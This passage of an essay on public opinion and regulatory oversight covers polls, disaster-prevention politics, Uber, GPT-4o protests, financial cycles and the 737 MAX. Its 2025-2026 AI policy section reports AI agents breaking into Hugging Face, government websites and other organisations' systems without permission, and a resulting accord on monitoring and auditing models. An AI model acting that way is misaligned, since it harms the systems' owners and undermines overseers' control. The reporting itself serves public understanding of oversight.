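Even over a longer period, a real effect could be too small to see. Suppose 22% of the population went from never using AI to using it heavily, and heavy use caused the whole 8-point gap between those groups in support for more regulation. National support would then fall by less than 2 points (0.22 × 8), which is within the margin of error of Annenberg's surveys. National figures can therefore rule out a collapse in demand for regulation, but not a slow decline among satisfied people.

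Other events could have raised demand for oversight while satisfaction lowered it. In Rutgers' surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Governments also acted on AI during 2026, which may have persuaded some people that enough was being done and others that there was something to worry about.

### Support that costs something

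People who tell a pollster that they want more regulation don't have to accept its drawbacks. If regulation made their favourite AI model slower, more expensive or less capable, they might drop their support as readily as many participants in the experiments gave up explanations.

The nonprofit Fathom, which works on AI governance, tried to test how firm people's support was. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes Fathom's online survey of 2,036 people, nearly two-thirds of whom used AI at least weekly. Participants first rated principles for a good future with AI, then considered the same principles with a trade-off attached, such as legal risks for companies or higher costs for taxpayers. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control.

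Fathom says that other principles (child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards) remained people's top priorities even when the trade-offs were explicit. Fathom has an interest in finding public support for AI governance, but it also reported the fall in support for cooperation, which was presumably less welcome. A more serious limitation is that the trade-offs involved legal risks for companies, which are easy to accept, and costs to taxpayers in general, which can feel remote. Losing access to a tool that saves someone an hour a day is a much more direct personal loss.

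In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose from pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature.

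The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs also favoured safety less strongly than others. They may expect to gain more from innovation, though Lundgren and Tallberg did not test that explanation.

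In the same study, people who trusted technology companies were about as likely to support regulating AI as people who did not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that satisfied customers oppose regulation. But people who saw AI as risky supported regulation more. If a long period without accidents makes AI seem less risky, it could reduce support for regulation even among people who never think about whether they are satisfied.

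As in Fathom's survey, respondents didn't have to give up anything they were using. "Innovation" is abstract in an invented proposal, and people may value it more when it means next month's version of an AI model they already pay for. A tougher test would be to ask heavy users whether they would wait three months for a new model so that an outside auditor could test it first. If people who are happy with their current model were much less willing to wait, that would be better evidence for the claim than any of these surveys provide.

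People who want AI regulation may distrust whoever would enforce it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over the same period, the share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, probably because a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. Someone who tells Annenberg that the government has done too little might oppose the next AI bill because they distrust whoever would enforce it, regardless of how well AI works for them.

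## Why do politicians leave popular systems alone?

Most Americans, including most heavy users of AI, tell pollsters that the government has done too little to regulate it. But legislators often leave a popular system alone even when many voters would accept more oversight. They may hear no complaints, expect no credit for preventing harm, or fear angering the system's users. Companies also spend heavily to prevent regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the other reasons matter.

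### Waiting for complaints

In the early 1980s, critics often accused the US Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress did oversee them, but in a way the critics had missed. The critics were looking for "police patrols", in which legislators read documents, commission studies and hold hearings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) describe this kind of oversight as "centralized, active, and direct". Congress preferred "fire alarms", giving citizens and interest groups ways to get information and challenge an agency's decisions, and stepping in when they complained.

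McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer fire-alarm oversight to police-patrol oversight. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that harmed nobody, and because it can examine only a sample, it may miss the decision that infuriated voters. With a fire alarm, the people who were harmed look for the problems themselves, mostly at their own expense. A legislator who then solves their problem earns their gratitude.

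They also argued that fire alarms could serve the public better than patrols. That is plausible when the people harmed know what happened and can organise. A factory owner whom an agency fines unfairly knows who did it and probably belongs to a trade association with a lobbyist. But a job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects doesn't know what happened and has no such association.

Suppose such a program wrongly rejects 10,000 good applicants, spread evenly across the 435 House districts, or about 23 per district. If one in ten suspects the program, and one in ten of those writes to their representative, Congress receives 100 letters and at least three-quarters of House members receive none. If all 10,000 lived in one district, one representative would get all 100 letters and would find it hard to ignore them.

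The number of complaints depends on how concentrated and well informed the victims are, as well as on how much damage the system does. When users don't complain, a legislator can't tell whether they are satisfied or don't know they were harmed, like the borrowers who had never heard of credit scores.

Someone also has to respond to complaints. Bernard Madoff's fraud, for example, continued despite repeated complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know much more about the procedures Congress uses to control agencies than about when individual legislators choose to intervene.

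Fire-alarm oversight, in which politicians rely on complaints to alert them to problems, works much better when a popular company threatens an organised industry. Taxi owners noticed Uber's effect on their income almost immediately, knew whom to blame, and already had contacts at city hall, so politicians heard about Uber early despite its popularity. Politicians are most likely to overlook systems that please many people and do scattered harm to people who can't trace it.

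### Few votes for prevention

Legislators could inspect a system before anyone complains, but they may get little credit for it. The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared how American voters responded to federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. Relief compensates people after a flood or hurricane and helps them rebuild. Preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, is meant to reduce the damage next time.

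They combined county records of spending and disaster damage with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their model estimates the vote share of the president's party in a county from the party's share at the previous election, recent disaster damage, and the logarithms of relief spending and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years. It also includes a separate term for each county and each election, which removes the influence of anything constant about a county, such as a long-standing loyalty to one party, and of anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a recession.

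Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending gained no detectable votes. The margin of error in their main estimate runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.1 for the same increase in preparedness spending, so a large reward is unlikely.

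Healy and Malhotra also calculated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage over the next four years, and about $15 in the long run. Given the standard error, the first figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. Both figures are also averages, so further projects might prevent less damage per dollar than those the government had already chosen. But even $1.60 of prevented damage is a good return on a dollar. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

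Healy and Malhotra attribute voters' neglect of disaster preparedness to myopia in their title, but their results suggest a slightly different explanation. They tested whether voters ignored preparedness because its benefits arrived under a later president, and found that voters didn't reward projects finished within one presidential term either. When they divided relief spending by who received it, only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes, while relief that helped a whole community, such as money to clear debris, did not. Voters seem to have rewarded politicians for direct payments rather than for dealing with the disaster, and an audit of an AI company provides no such payment.

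Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Participants also said how likely they were to re-elect imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

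To check that people weren't just giving the answer that sounded right, Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. State legislatures had put 11 measures solely about disaster preparedness on general election ballots since 1990, and voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. One more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%, so we can conclude only that prevention isn't especially unpopular.

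Both studies could be right. The researchers told participants what each imaginary governor had spent, but real voters see relief on the news after a hurricane and may never hear about a flood wall that held. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports Short's view that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention. But officials who do so without telling voters may still gain no votes from it.

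Other studies differ on whether voters reward politicians for protecting them against disasters. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French mayors who adopted plans to prevent natural disasters were not rewarded at the next election. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that California's temporary bans on insurers dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires had no overall effect on support for incumbents. But Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that a programme to help households in Mexico City cope with water shortages did win votes for the party that ran it. The programme changed where people got their water, so they could notice it at home before the next serious shortage.

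Voters who don't reward prevention may be acting rationally rather than short-sightedly. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention but would still punish one who spent more, because they can't observe politicians' motives. For example, a voter who sees an expensive flood wall going up may not know whether the mayor is protecting the town or rewarding a builder who donated to the campaign.

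Unlike with flood defence, companies pay much of the cost of AI oversight, so a politician can support it without raising taxes. But its benefits are at least as hard to see. If an auditor finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it, voters see an AI model that works, just as they would have if there had been no flaw.

### The allegiance of consumers

Politicians could leave an obscure chemical plant alone as easily as a popular app if nobody complains about it and voters don't reward prevention. Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power explains why popularity itself might protect a company. They compare Amazon with an electricity supplier and Lego. People depend on their electricity supplier but don't love it, and they want the state to stop it overcharging them. Lego is something people love but could live without. Many people both like Amazon and depend on it, so a politician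 who threatens its service can expect angry voters.

The theory is hard to test because politicians can anticipate this anger. A legislator who never proposes a rule may fear Amazon's customers, agree with the company, or be busy with other work.

Culpepper and Thelen borrow the idea of a "permissive consensus" from research on European integration. For decades, people in the member states broadly approved of the European project without following the details, which left their leaders free to make deals. That consensus ended after the Maastricht Treaty, which led to the euro and limited how much national governments could spend and borrow. In this analogy, consumers give technology companies similar freedom while the services are cheap and convenient, but they can withdraw it.

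Culpepper and Thelen expect the consensus to collapse in two situations. One is when the interests of consumers and the company visibly split. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The European Parliament was already working on a new privacy law, which companies had lobbied hard over but the public had paid little attention to. The scandal turned the law into a dispute between internet users and the companies that held their data, and Culpepper and Thelen credit the outrage with helping to strengthen the law.

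The consensus also collapses when events make people think as citizens, even if the service still suits them as consumers. Uber's opponents in Denmark argued that its drivers were evading the taxes that pay for the welfare state, an argument that could persuade even passengers who enjoyed the cheap rides. The country's largest union paid for comic videos about "Poul Uberman", an Uber enthusiast whose colleagues and mother-in-law, who is in a nursing home, show him what Uber is doing to public services. The videos had over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

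The theory has some support, but Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that platform power is too recent to test systematically, so their cases only illustrate the argument. The Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper works, says in a summary that their data show parliaments are less likely than insulated regulators to challenge platforms, but in the article they present this only as an expectation, with a few examples.

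Comparing Uber with Airbnb comes closer to testing the theory. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city where they ride and can vote there, while Airbnb's guests mostly live elsewhere. City governments have generally regulated Airbnb more strictly, as the theory predicts. However, Airbnb also faced opposition from tenants who blamed it for the housing shortage, and from hotel owners and their unions, so the difference may have had little to do with where its customers vote.

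Culpepper and Thelen also concede that consumers have no obvious reason to oppose a rule that leaves a service as convenient as before. Platform power therefore predicts that satisfied users will defend the service, but not that they will object to oversight of it. Culpepper and Thelen cite a 2018 survey as evidence that people trust technology companies more than regulators. In it, 56% of Americans wanted the companies to restrict false information online, and 39% wanted the government to do so. That question is a poor measure of attitudes toward oversight, because someone might let the government inspect Facebook but not let it decide which news is true.

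### What Uber's users defended

In July 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio supported a limit on the growth of Uber and similar companies while the city studied traffic congestion. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars and invited them to email the mayor and the city council. It also bought television advertisements. The city dropped the limit within a week of the option's release.

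Uber's users helped defeat a limit on the number of cars, which is probably the clearest success for platform power. But the city kept its traffic study, the part of the plan that most resembled oversight, and Uber agreed to provide more data for the study.

The victory over the limit didn't last, either. In August 2018, the council stopped issuing most new licences for a year and told the city to set minimum pay for drivers, although Uber again asked its customers to object. By then, there were many more cars on the streets, and several drivers who were struggling with debt or low earnings had killed themselves. New Yorkers still used Uber, but people were now arguing about drivers' lives as well as waiting times.

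London's dispute involved safety. In September 2017, Transport for London, the city's transport authority, refused to renew Uber's licence because of how the company reported serious crimes and checked drivers' backgrounds. Uber asked its customers to sign a petition, and more than 500,000 people signed within about a day. Of these cases, this comes closest to the strong form of the claim, that people fight oversight of a system because it serves them well.

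But the petition was called "Save your Uber in London", and signing it was a way to keep the service. Nobody asked these people whether they would accept stricter checks on drivers if the cars kept running. I suspect most would have, but they couldn't say so by signing a petition.

London's transport authority did not give in. Uber kept operating during its appeal, and its new chief executive apologised. In June 2018, a court granted Uber a 15-month licence with conditions, after the company changed its practices and accepted that the original refusal was justified. Culpepper and Thelen would expect a regulator and a court to resist popular pressure better than a legislature, although London's elected mayor chairs the authority and had supported the refusal.

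In 2019, Transport for London again refused Uber a licence. It had found that some drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips this way. A passenger who checked the photograph would have seen the right face and had no reason to complain, so a fire alarm, which relies on complaints, would not have caught the problem. Uber won another licence in court in 2020.

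In California, customers could vote on the question themselves. Under a 2019 state law, Uber and similar companies risked having to treat their drivers as employees, so they wrote Proposition 22 to exempt themselves. Uber threatened to leave the state if the measure failed, according to Good Authority's introduction to its interview with Thelen. In November 2020, about 59% of voters approved it.

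The companies spent over $200 million on the campaign, around ten times as much as their opponents and about $20 for every vote in favour. They also told voters that most drivers wanted to stay independent, so some people may have supported the measure out of sympathy for the drivers. The measure concerned drivers' employment rights, so the vote is only indirect evidence of how people feel when someone wants to check a company's work.

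These cases are famous partly because the companies did well, at least at first. TikTok's attempt in March 2024 failed. The app urged its American users to phone Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, and within a week the House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65. Some members took the calls as proof that the app gave its owner too much influence. The bill was about national security, which encourages people to think as citizens, so this failure also fits Culpepper and Thelen's theory. But a theory that explains both victories and defeats needs a way to predict which will happen.

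### The protests over GPT-4o

Users of AI have also organised to defend a product. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-5 model and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o. Others had come to think of it as a friend and found its replacement cold. They protested online, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that removing the model so suddenly had been a mistake.

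These users were protesting against the company, not resisting oversight, since no regulator or auditor had asked for the change. In Uber's campaigns, by contrast, the company and its customers were on the same side.

The protests in September 2025 are harder to classify. OpenAI had begun routing users' emotionally sensitive messages to a more cautious model, even when they had chosen GPT-4o. It had announced this plan soon after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Checking messages and switching models is oversight by the operator, and many users objected that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

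But many also complained that OpenAI had switched models without telling them. They wanted the company to be more open, which would make outside oversight easier. So the same person could object to OpenAI checking their conversations and still want somebody to oversee the company.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That could have been hundreds of thousands of people, and they protested again with petitions and a campaign called #keep4o. This time the company went ahead. The remaining users were too few to change its mind, and they were probably far more attached to the model than most satisfied customers are to the products they use.

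OpenAI itself decided to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, so the protests by users can't show how legislators would have responded if a regulator had ordered the withdrawal. Such an order would have been a much better test. OpenAI could have sent many upset customers to their legislators, as Uber did in New York. The users could have sincerely described how the model helped them, and legislators would have had to weigh this against harms that most of those users had never experienced.

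### Users or money?

Culpepper and Thelen argue that a company whose service voters depend on already has a political advantage, so lobbying is not internet companies' main source of power. They report that these companies spent $50 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, three times as much as in 2009, which offers a simpler explanation for politicians' restraint.

It is hard to separate the influence of a company's money from that of its users, because companies use money to mobilize their users. When Facebook wanted to offer Indians a free but limited set of internet services in 2015, it spent $45 million on publicity and urged people to write to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning its consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the plan. Without the campaign, far fewer people would have written, so counting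 the letters would exaggerate how strongly users felt.

AI is a useful case for comparing the explanations because the industry is rich but the public is wary of it. If politicians hold back mainly because they fear satisfied users, AI companies should have less protection from oversight than Uber had. If an industry's money is enough to make politicians hold back, AI companies should avoid oversight despite the public's wariness.

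In 2025, several large technology companies and trade groups supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it as part of a budget bill. State officials from both parties and child-safety groups campaigned against it, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote is strong evidence that money can't secure every result the industry wants. Satisfied users of AI played no obvious part on either side.

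The industry had more success in changing details. New York's legislature passed an AI safety bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign in December cut the maximum to $1 million and moved closer to California's less demanding law. Few voters follow the size of a fine in an AI bill, so a politician who reduces it has little to fear from them and probably hears much more from lobbyists.

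AI investors and executives also began to spend on elections. In August 2025, they launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry's money did not all go to one side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

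One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. An early advertisement from the fund's network attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration authorities. If many voters were keen to protect their AI models from regulation, the obvious advertisement would have warned them that Bores was a threat to ChatGPT. The people paying to defeat him apparently didn't expect voters to object to AI regulation.

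## What brings oversight back, and what keeps it in place when nothing goes wrong?

If users rarely complain about a system and voters give politicians little credit for preventing harm, stricter oversight will often come only after a visible failure. Researchers have studied the extent to which failures lead to stricter oversight, and what happens to the new rules as people forget the failure.

### After a disaster

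The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events. These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or hint at worse to come, and that politicians and the public learn about at roughly the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effects differed widely.

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress, which had been stuck on oil spill legislation for fourteen years, passed a law in August 1990. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to less change. According to a book summary from the distributor Woodslane, this was because the accident's effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already highly polarized.

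It is well established that disasters draw attention to a problem, but much less certain that they change policy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, stresses that the effects of these events vary over time and across policy areas. In a later paper, Birkland argues that an event gives people who already want a particular change better arguments for it. That would explain how the SEC could propose its audit trail only 20 days after the flash crash. It also means a disaster may achieve little if nobody has a plan ready.

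Many harms can't become focusing events. A formula that refuses credit to thousands of reliable people in different towns does its damage gradually, and there is nothing for a news crew to film.

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention follows a cycle. A problem exists for some time before the public notices it, becomes alarmed, and grows enthusiastic about solving it. People then realize how much a solution would cost and lose interest, and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of this against the history of American government agencies and found that organizational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. This timing matters because agencies usually continue to exist after the alarm that led to their creation has faded.

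Downs used the environment as his example, but it fits only half of his theory. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's lists of the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had lasted. A later article from the same research institute, *Public Opinion on the Environment*, reports that large majorities in every social group want the federal government to play a substantial role. People can stop thinking about a problem and still want someone to deal with it, so falling attention is poor evidence that they would accept weaker oversight.

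### Financial rules in booms and crashes

Finance has the longest record of rules being loosened and tightened again. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) examined ten famous booms and crashes, beginning with the South Sea Bubble of 1720. In most, governments loosened rules or supervision while prices were rising, often subsidizing credit too, and tightened the rules after the crash. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720 banned new joint-stock companies unless Parliament approved them. Parliament repealed it under intense lobbying in 1825, at the height of the next bubble.

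The repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act is the case that best fits the claim that good results weaken oversight. Congress passed the act in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, to keep ordinary banking separate from investment banking. It repealed the act in 1999. Dagher attributes the growing pressure for repeal partly to the fact that banks had recently taken on a wider range of activities without trouble, but also to new technology and lobbying. Economists still disagree about whether the repeal did any harm.

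In the late 1990s, Brooksley Born, head of the CFTC, wanted to ask for public comment on the lack of oversight of privately traded derivatives. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC all opposed her. Born left in 1999, and the next year Congress exempted most of these contracts from the CFTC's rules. Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve chairman, was among those who later called the exemption one of the causes of the 2008 crisis.

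Dagher chose these ten episodes because they ended in crashes, so we can't tell from them how often a government loosened its rules and nothing bad happened. He acknowledges that regulation is hard to measure and that Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fits his pattern least well. Loose rules may also have caused some of the booms, rather than the reverse. The effect of satisfaction is also hard to separate from the effect of money. For example, mortgage bankers and brokers gave nearly $847,000 to George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, more than three times what they had given in 2000.

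Even without lobbyists, a long quiet period could weaken the rules. Aizenman's *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation* models voters who use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the risk of a crisis. In the model, each year without a crisis makes them want less regulation.

Suppose voters start out thinking the annual risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, for an average estimate of 5.5%. After ten quiet years, their average estimate falls to about 3.5%, and after twenty to about 2.2%. If a rule is worth keeping only when the risk is above 3%, they will want to drop it after 14 quiet years. But if the true risk were 10%, there would be a 23% chance of 14 quiet years.

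These voters aren't being careless, and they are right to drop the rule if the true risk is 1%. But this invented example leaves out the possibility that the rule was preventing crises. A lack of crises while a rule is in place is weak evidence about the risk without it.

Politicians can also loosen rules for reasons of their own. In the model in *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters that they are competent. This would produce the same cycle as satisfied voters, so we can't tell from the history which explanation is right.

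The cycle continued after Dagher's last case. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, and Dagher reports that financial regulation began to lose popularity a few years later, as the economy recovered. *Regulatory Cycles*, his short account in ProMarket, describes a Senate vote to relax the rules for small and mid-sized banks. That bill became law in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the looser rules, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own weaker supervision after the change.

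### The Boeing 737 MAX

From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled flight by a U.S. airline. During those years, the Federal Aviation Administration relied increasingly on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, and Congress had long allowed it to authorize company employees to do some of the work. In 2009, Boeing moved to a system in which the company, instead of the FAA, chose the employees who would act on the agency's behalf. On 5 October 2018, a law that had passed the Senate by 93 votes to 6 extended delegation. It required the FAA to hand over the tasks listed in a company's approved procedures manual unless the agency found a reason not to.

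Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia 24 days later, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX, crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward on the wing, which could make the nose pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development without ensuring that everyone who needed to know at the FAA understood the change. It had also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

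The 2018 law shows that policy was still moving towards more delegation when the existing system had already failed. The law can't have caused the crashes, because the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The MAX also benefited from the 737's good reputation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) calls it the 12th derivative of the 737, and the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate. Decades of 737 flights provided good evidence about the unchanged parts but none about MCAS.

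Even the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX did not bring enough oversight. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and after most other countries had done so.

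After loosening oversight, Congress tightened it in December 2020. The new law gave the FAA the power to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf, introduced penalties for managers who pressure them, and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. But the law dealt mainly with design approval. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, a manufacturing error that better design approval would not have prevented.

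Oversight weakened during a long run of safe flying, but that success may only have removed an obstacle for people who already wanted it weaker. The safety record probably made delegation easier to defend, because nobody could point to recent deaths. But companies had lobbied for delegation, and it saved the government money. JURIST lists "production pressures" first among the House committee's explanations, and Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's Democratic leaders blame faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

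### American AI policy, 2025 to 2026

AI policy is a current example of this process. In 2025, President Trump mostly worked to reduce AI regulation. He revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office. In December, after the Senate had refused to block states' AI laws, he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Then developers' own systems began to cause trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that warning signs had appeared two months earlier, and that OpenAI acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had got into other organizations'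 systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed an incident.

On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists more disclosures within the next two weeks: an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health statistics site, unexpected activity on American government websites, and OpenAI's decisions to pause training its most advanced models and delay a release.

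On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring its models, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an outside auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee oversee all of this. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump's adviser David Sacks as treating it as "mission accomplished".

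The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The visible failures clearly mattered, because the accord calls for companies to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes the incidents they had just disclosed. But the Hugging Face attack was not enough by itself, since the president was still talking about a hoax two months later.

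Fear of future failures played some part too. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which were not involved in these incidents. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the summit took place after technology executives suggested that companies should slow down or risk losing control of AI.

Elections are another explanation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, describes opposition to data centres as a problem for Republicans before the midterms on 3 November. It cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails". Bloomberg reported that on 19 November, after the election,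 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This change in tone fits the electoral explanation, but the December deadlines fit it less well because they fell after the vote.

The industry had its own reasons to sign the accord, and satisfied users of AI had no obvious role in it. A voluntary promise may delay a stricter law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The Straits Times also notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political fund aligned with the president.

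Unlike an oil spill, these failures were not visible to the public. People learned about them because companies reviewed their own records and disclosed what they found, or because outsiders went looking. Transluce, an independent research lab, found the attempted attack on an Education Department website. The Australian intrusion took place on 18 June and became public on 24 September. Without company reviews and outside investigations, there might have been no visible failures to revive the demand for oversight.

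American finance has tried voluntary supervision. In 2004, the SEC let large investment banks opt in to supervision as whole groups, in return for a more flexible rule on how much capital they had to hold. Dagher notes that the banks could withdraw whenever they liked. The SEC ended the scheme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and its chairman concluded that voluntary regulation does not work. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because they did not get a weaker rule in exchange for signing, but they are just as free to leave.

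The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry has more force. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency began the inquiry that summer under its existing powers, so it didn't need a new law or a change of tone from the president.

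The Senate also held a hearing, called "Rogue AI", the day after the accord. Painter (2026), president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified there in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urged legislators to examine the failures with the aim of regulating. By early December, the accord had produced dates and promises but no law. If a year now passes without a serious incident, we will learn whether these commitments or the attention from Congress last.

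### Reports from people who nearly crashed

Collecting reports of near misses is one form of oversight that doesn't depend on disasters or angry customers. In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

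The FAA responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but few trusted the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports in 1976 and removes names from them before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

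It is hard to say how many accidents the reports have prevented. They are voluntary, so a rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous or only that pilots have become more conscientious about reporting. But the number of reports is good evidence that people will report on a system that mostly works, as long as reporting is easy and safe. The main drawback is that some people who broke a rule escape punishment.

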